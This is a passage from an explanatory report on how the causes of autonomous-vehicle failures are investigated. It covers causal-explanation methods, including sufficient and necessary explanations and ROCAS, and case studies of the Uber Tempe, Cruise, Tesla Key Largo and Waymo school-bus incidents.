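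*CorrectAD* (2025) describes a way to look for causes outside the network instead. A language model receives video from six cameras and the planned path, and classifies the cause of the collision as foreground, background or weather. For the crossing, it might output "weather", which would be useful for choosing new training images. But the output would be the same whether the driving model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and drove on, and these faults may need different repairs.

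Developers can restore some of the missing steps by training the model to output detected objects along with its trajectory. These outputs are weaker evidence than a modular system's object list. A modular planner usually receives only that list, so an investigator can correct it and rerun the planner to see what it would have done. An end-to-end model's trajectory may not depend on its list, so the investigator has to change the internal values that produce the list and check whether the trajectory changes too.

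A probe can also narrow the search for a fault. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 had information about obstacles that its plans still hit, so the fault arose after the network had encoded them. Reasoning traces are less dependable. When Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed recorded driving clips, the trace changed in only 48.4% of the 19,461 cases with the largest trajectory deviations. Even a changed trace only suggests a cause, which the investigator must still test.

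### When no single factor was the cause

Once the wrong output is known, the natural next step is to remove one factor at a time and replay the run. This can fail to find any cause. Suppose that another car hits a pedestrian in low sun (a), with a hedge partly hiding the person (b) and dirt on the camera lens (c). Replays with different factors left in give these results:

| Factors present | Result |
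|---|---|
| Low sun, hedge, dirty lens | Crash |
| Low sun, hedge | Crash |
| Low sun, dirty lens | Crash |
| Hedge, dirty lens | Crash |
| Dirty lens | Crash |
| Low sun | No crash |
| Hedge | No crash |
| None | No crash |

The car crashes whenever (a and b) or c holds. Removing any one factor from the original scene does not prevent the crash, so an investigator who asked only whether the crash would have happened "but for" the dirt, the sun or the hedge would conclude that none of them caused it.

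Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, published in October, define two kinds of explanation that deal with this:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of factors that reproduces the failure when all the others are absent, and that contains no smaller set which does so.
- A necessary explanation is a set of factors whose removal from the original scene prevents the failure, and that contains no smaller set which does so.

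Here the sufficient explanations are {a, b} and {c}. The necessary explanations are {a, c} and {b, c}. Removing a and b would not prevent the crash, because the dirty lens (c) would still cause it. No single factor is necessary in this example, so "necessary" applies to each set as a whole.

Engineers can use sufficient explanations to reproduce a failure and necessary ones to avoid it. The dirty lens appears in both necessary explanations, so the company has to deal with it and also make the car cope with either low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. If an engineer found only {a, b} and retrained the network for that combination, the cars could still fail when the lens is dirty.

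These definitions build on the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular past events. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, June 2026) had applied the theory to a simulated car, with two added conditions. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car had observed, and a replay counts as reproducing the failure only if the car crashes in the same way. Without these conditions, an investigator might blame an obstacle further down the road or mistake a different crash for the original one. Across 32 crashes, each with 6 to 15 obstacles present, two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce the crash.

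### Finding the sets without trying every combination

Fifteen factors have 32,768 possible combinations, too many to replay one by one if each takes minutes. The October algorithm for finding a necessary explanation reduces the work in four steps:

1. It removes random sets of obstacles from the failed run, 50 times in the main tests, and simulates each result.
2. It keeps the smallest sets that changed the outcome. Each obstacle scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it.
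3. It removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
4. It looks for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

In the example above, the random trials might reveal {a, c} but not {b, c}. Low sun and the dirty lens would then each score 1/2 and the hedge 0. The algorithm would remove the sun, and the crash would recur. It would then remove the dirt as well and return {a, c}. Bad scores only slow the search, and the algorithm always finds an explanation as long as the crash does not occur on an empty track.

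Yaacov and colleagues tested the method in two driving simulators on crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles. It needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in all 75 settings, but the reduction ranged from about 5% to 78%. They also used the explanations to generate similar scenes in which the car did not fail. With 400 simulations per crash, these scenes were closer to the original than those from two other methods in 74 of the 75 settings. Random search, one of those two methods, succeeded just as often in the simpler simulator but made larger changes.

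The main weakness for an investigator is that the definition counts any change of outcome. Removing an obstacle may only make the car hit a different one, so someone has to check that the new run is safe. The method also treats each obstacle as either present or absent. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends it to changes of position and gives more weight to causes where a small change avoids the crash. For low sun, the equivalent would be to find how many degrees higher the sun would have to be to avoid the crash. All these tests took place in simulators where the same scene always gives the same run. A model that draws random numbers would need several replays for each combination.

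### Changing the car's settings as well as the scene

The cause of a crash can lie partly in the scene and partly in the software's settings. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for both kinds of cause. In one case, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout behind a red truck. A neural network estimated the probability that the car should brake, and the software braked whenever this exceeded 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red light and raised the estimate to about 0.2.

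ROCAS first replays the accident in a simulator and changes the scene as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. Here, removing the truck was enough. It then compares the messages between modules in the two runs and looks for the module whose messages first diverged sharply. Finally, it changes that module's settings in the original scene. Raising the braking threshold prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not. The car must also drive as before until shortly before the accident, which rules out trivial fixes such as keeping it parked.

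Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types whose causes were already known. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types. No setting could have prevented the other two, which included collisions where another vehicle drove into the stationary car. Identifying the responsible module first narrowed the search through Apollo's 1,114 settings by 85.8% on average. A search without this step found nothing in 12 hours.

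Changing a setting can prevent an accident even if that setting was not the fault. In a case where the car responded to the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.9, the car might drive through a red light if the network put the probability of red at only 0.8. Feng and colleagues checked the new settings on 200 further cases and found no new hazards, but the cases were slightly altered versions of the original runs and may have contained few such lights. They say a person still has to work out why the setting mattered. For end-to-end models, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered the accident but not the part of the software responsible.

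### Working from a recording alone

Investigators cannot always rebuild the scene in a simulator. The system that Seegers and colleagues presented in November 2026 uses only a fault report and one recording from the truck. Ordinary programs select the relevant data, and a language model condenses them into a chronological chain of events. Several AI agents then look for causes in different ways, for example by building a fault tree or tracing calls through the code. The system merges their hypotheses and gives a higher rank to those that several agents reached independently.

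The person who reports a fault often suggests a cause, which can mislead readers. The system therefore removes the suggestion from the description and gives it to only one agent. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. Briefly exceeding a speed limit had switched off the search for undrivable ground, but the reporter blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the full report accepted the reporter's theory, whereas the system found the real cause but ranked it third. In another incident, only the agent that examined the reporter's theory found the right explanation, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

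On 12 past incidents, the results were:

| | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the top hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A difference of two incidents could be due to chance. Finding the right file also does not mean the explanation is right. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual fixes judged the system's top three hypotheses. One accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, the other in only four. Both found the chain of events more consistently useful, and each said it narrowed the search to the right area or better in nine incidents.

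The faults, such as errors in geometry or in handling the truck's state, also had fixes in the source code. When a network misses a pedestrian because of its weights, there may be no faulty line of code. The system could still show that the detector's score was too low, but explaining the score would require replaying the network.

### A trial with known causes

The pilot by Priyadershi and colleagues involved a learned component, and they knew the right answers because they had disturbed the 1,996 clips themselves. Comparing clean and disturbed clips directly revealed effects of all seven disturbances, but the structural causal model linked only three to the trajectory at a strict statistical threshold. SHAP ranked the true disturbance in its top five in 52.9% of matched silent failures. A learned diagnosis, working from later signals alone, named the correct disturbance in 30.4% of cases,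 compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common one.

In one silent failure, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in an image with altered brightness. The planned trajectory deviated by 32.37 metres on the researchers' measure, more than twice the threshold for the largest quarter of deviations, but the reasoning trace did not change. Four of SHAP's top five features described the shape of the trajectory, which was a result of the failure, and brightness ranked only eighth. The causal model's data included the name of the disturbance, but the anomaly it detected was also a later symptom.

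The 30.4% matters most to an investigator, who has only the later signals and no label naming the disturbance. Diagnosis from those signals was no better than guessing, even with only seven possible answers. The direct comparison worked because it had a clean copy of every clip. An investigator can sometimes make such a copy, for example by editing the glare out of a frame, which is a reason to prefer replay to diagnosis from records where possible. The trial covers only one driving model, and a better diagnostic method might do well on the same data.

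### Tracing the fault and testing the fix

Suppose replays have shown that the network misses partly hidden pedestrians in low sun. The company still has to find out why the network learned to miss them.

| Possible origin | What to check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How many images show partly hidden people in low sun, and whether their labels are right | There are few such images, and adding more fixes the fault |
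| Training run | Whether copies trained on the same data from other random starts also fail | Only some of the copies fail |
| Design | Score thresholds, image resolution and the number of frames the network combines | The fault disappears when one of these changes |
| Operating conditions | Whether the light, the lens and the street were within the approved limits | The car was outside its operational design domain, or the lens was dirty |

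Retraining needs a control, because it can change every weight. If a network trained with 5,000 extra low-sun images finds the pedestrian, the extra images may have helped, or the result may be due to chance variation between training runs. The company should therefore train several networks with the low-sun images and several with 5,000 extra images of other scenes. If, say, all five networks with low-sun images find the pedestrian and only one of the five others does, the lack of low-sun images is the likely cause. McDermid and colleagues describe a related method that deletes training examples and retrains the network to see which ones had the most influence. This is impractical for large datasets, so researchers usually estimate the influence mathematically.

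A sufficient explanation is a good template for testing the fix. Engineers keep the low sun and the hedge, and vary the pedestrian's clothes, the street and the car's speed. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how a language model can automate this by proposing a cause and listing the conditions that new scenes should preserve. It treats the proposal only as a candidate, because the explanation may be incomplete or rely too much on the fault label given to the model.

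The engineers should keep the test scenes out of the retraining data. If the new network misses nothing in 300 randomly chosen scenes, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that its failure rate in such scenes is below about 1%. They also need to test it on ordinary scenes, because it may brake for hedges with nobody behind them.

### Causes that a replay cannot show

A replay may show that low sun and a hedge made the network miss the pedestrian, and the training records may show that the training data contained few such scenes. Neither finding explains why the company released the car in that state. Engineers may not have thought of the combination, or a manager may have dropped it from the test plan to meet a deadline. Drivers may have reported similar near misses that nobody followed up. The investigator has to look for these causes in test plans, emails, fault reports and interviews.

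McDermid and colleagues argue that people have to account for the decisions that shaped a system. For each technical finding, an investigator can therefore ask who made the decision behind it, what they knew at the time and which check should have caught the problem. If the finding is a dirty lens, the investigator would look at the cleaning schedule and at who decided that the car could drive without a working dirt sensor.

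Technical and organisational causes can also combine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) attributes the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car to repeated misclassification by the software, disabled emergency braking, an inattentive safety driver and weak oversight. If the company in the example only retrains its network, the same test plan may miss the next gap in the data.

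## What investigations of real accidents have shown

Four cases from US roads show how accident investigations go in practice: a death during testing, an injury caused by a driverless taxi, a lawsuit over a driver-assistance system, and a software repair that may not have worked. The useful questions in each case are what the vehicle recorded, who could read the records, what cause people found, and whether the opacity of a learned component hindered them.

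### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, received comprehensive data from Uber on what the sensors detected, how the software classified each object and what the car planned to do. Uber also played back the sensor data at the investigators' request.

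The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and shows how the software classified the woman and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
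| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and began a new prediction. It also treated every object classified as "other" as stationary. As she walked across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, many of them stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

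This error used up most of the available time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres and relied on the operator to intervene, although the car gave no alert when the suppression began. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

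The speeds in the timeline allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car travelled about 22 metres during the 1.2-second delay. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking would have built up too slowly. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped much less than keeping track of her movement.

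Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

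The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not explain why the classifier kept changing its classification. The classifier was probably a learned component, so the reason might have been hard to find. The investigators did not need it, because the surrounding design should have tolerated uncertain classifications. An engineer who had to stop the changes would have needed to know the reason, and the classifier's opacity might then have been a serious obstacle.

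Uber tested its changes by running the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber ran the test itself, on a scene its engineers had been studying for months, and the new version contained other changes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), on a one-mile loop.

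### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 6 metres. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains a report on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise going through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame.

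Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the first contact with the woman. To do so, it would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds earlier, about when she landed in its lane. It began braking and steering 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

What happened next was avoidable, and Exponent could follow it step by step:

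1. The taxi's collision detector registered an impact and used the latest tracking data to work out where it had occurred.
2. The laser scanners that supplied this data could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.
3. The software responds less severely to a side impact than to a frontal one. It chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
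4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in the map's label for the lane edge kept the software from accepting its position.
5. The taxi drove on and reached 12 km/h. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the first contact, because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a malfunction.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

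Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how road users would move. Exponent calls this model "end-to-end", but it was one module in a larger system, and the car recorded its predictions. The taxi's planning did not consider that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, and Exponent says this contributed to the first collision. The dragging instead resulted from the connections between the tracker, the collision detector and the map. The software had also stopped classifying the woman consistently as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because the software responded to a collision with a pedestrian in the same way as to one with any other non-vehicle object.

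People outside the company have less information. The public version of Exponent's analysis blacks out much of its description of the software, including parts of the collision detector. Exponent also wrote that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the design.

Cruise's engineers quickly understood the basic facts. At 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, a director reported in an internal chat that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. Shortly after noon, engineers showed their colleagues a graph of the movement. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

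Even so, Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". In meetings with officials, they played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three of these meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

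Quinn Emanuel's account also has limits. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not describe General Motors' internal discussions.

### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

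In a fatal crash, a Tesla recorded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, uploaded it to the company within moments, and marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how others eventually obtained the data. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The families sued, and Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police and sought help from a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the key data in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

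A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted Tesla's own copy of the data from the central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered it to pay the costs of recovering them. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

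The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead, and had planned a path straight through the parked vehicle. At 100 km/h, a car covers 35 metres in about 1.3 seconds. The two sides made arguments that did not depend on knowing why the software had planned that path. The families' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same data proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

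In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, according to Claims Journal (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so the verdict may change. Even if it stands, the jury's division of responsibility is a legal judgement and does not identify a technical fault.

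The dispute shows why investigators should copy a computer's memory before switching it on. An expert witness for the families explained that switching on the Autopilot computer starts automatic processes, including software updates, that could destroy the snapshot. Tesla had proposed switching on the computer to find out what it held. The hacker objected and worked from a copy. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data if a similar crash happened today.

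### Waymo's repair for school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's field monitoring identified a case from 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

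Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that one of its waiting cars was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The filing does not specify whether the prediction method is a neural network, though it probably is. Either way, the hazard arose from the interaction between the changed prediction method and the older features.

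Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a software repair that no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. It said the repaired cars did better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the repair. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether the company had developed an appropriate fix.

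On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the repair (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the repair was adequate and to look for the causes of the later incidents, but opening it does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

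NHTSA's statement shows that the behaviour continued, but not how much the repair helped. The installation ended only eight weeks after the first known case and almost a year before the query. If there had been 60 incidents, 24 in the first eight weeks and 36 in the following 40 or so school weeks, most would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 3 a week to 0.9.

A fair test would compare the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which Waymo cars failed, before and after the repair. Waymo could calculate both rates from its logs. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that repaired cars fail at fewer than one in 2,000 stopped buses.

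The incidents also need to be sorted by cause, because cars can pass a school bus for different reasons. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the repair. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there were no crashes. The report is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

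If that account is right, the November repair could not have prevented this incident, because the car had not moved off to avoid obstructing the bus. Waymo could train its assistants better or require a second opinion before a car passes a bus. Explaining a learned component could also help. Replaying the camera images with small changes might show why the software needed to ask about flashing lights and extended stop arms in clear daylight.

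Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo replied to the query by saying it has had no citations since March. That suggests an improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also undercount incidents, since the 22 September incident did not lead to one. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, about twice the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, although the two counts may cover different periods.

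When a company cannot yet show that a repair works, it can restrict where and when its cars drive. In another 2026 recall, for software that could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. The Austin school district had similarly asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave. An assessor can use position records to check whether cars followed such a restriction, without understanding the software.

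### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the records contained | Who could read them | What people found | Was the model's complexity the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Sensor data, classifications, predicted paths, video of the operator | Uber, and the NTSB with Uber's help | A distracted operator, weak safety management and software that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions | No |
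| Cruise | Sensor data and the outputs of separate modules | Cruise and its consultants | A frontal impact treated as a side impact, and a map error | No |
| Tesla | Detected objects and the planned path | Tesla, and the families' lawyers after more than five years | Shared responsibility, with an appeal pending | No, the obstacle was access |
| Waymo | The company's own logs, and video from school buses | Waymo, and regulators to the extent that it supplies data | A conflict between yielding features for the recalled software; later incidents still under investigation | Not yet known |

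The Uber and Cruise investigations went well largely because the cars ran modular software and recorded what each module passed to the next. Investigators could see that Uber's sensors had detected the woman and that the software had predicted her path incorrectly. In the Cruise case, they could trace an incorrect position from the tracker to the collision detector and then to the decision to pull over.

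If the Tempe car had used an end-to-end model, the NTSB could still have discovered the operator's phone use, Volvo's disabled automatic emergency braking, the poor supervision and any separate rule that suppressed braking for one second. But investigators might not have had a table of classifications showing that the software kept losing the woman's earlier positions. To find a similar weakness, engineers would have to replay the approach with different numbers of past frames and check whether the trajectory changed. That takes longer than reading a log, and the result is easier to dispute.

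We cannot tell from these cases how often opacity prevents people from finding a cause. It did not do so in the Uber, Cruise and Tesla cases, but even if those were a random sample, the true share of accidents in which it does could be as high as 63% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The sample is not random, because these cases became well known after someone died or was seriously injured and because their public records were unusually detailed. A company that cannot explain a minor crash may never publish anything about it. All four cases also happened on US roads, so they are little guide to accidents involving aircraft or robots.
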